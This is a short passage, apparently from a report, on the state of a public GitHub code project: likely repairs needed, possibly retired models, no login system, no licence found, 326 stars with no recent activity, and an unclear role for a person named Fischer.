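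The code will probably need some repairs to run now. According to the notes, it may call models that no longer exist, and the local version has no login system, so it isn't ready for the open internet. SourcePulse found no licence in the project's introductory notes, though there may be one elsewhere in the files. Without a licence, people can read the code but generally have no right to reuse it. The project had 326 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, but in the previous month it had gained none, and nobody had reported a bug or proposed a change.

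SourcePulse doesn't name the maintainers of the public code, so the release doesn't show whether Fischer is still involved. No profile, interview or post found from 2025 or 2026 gives his current role, though his social media accounts may list it.
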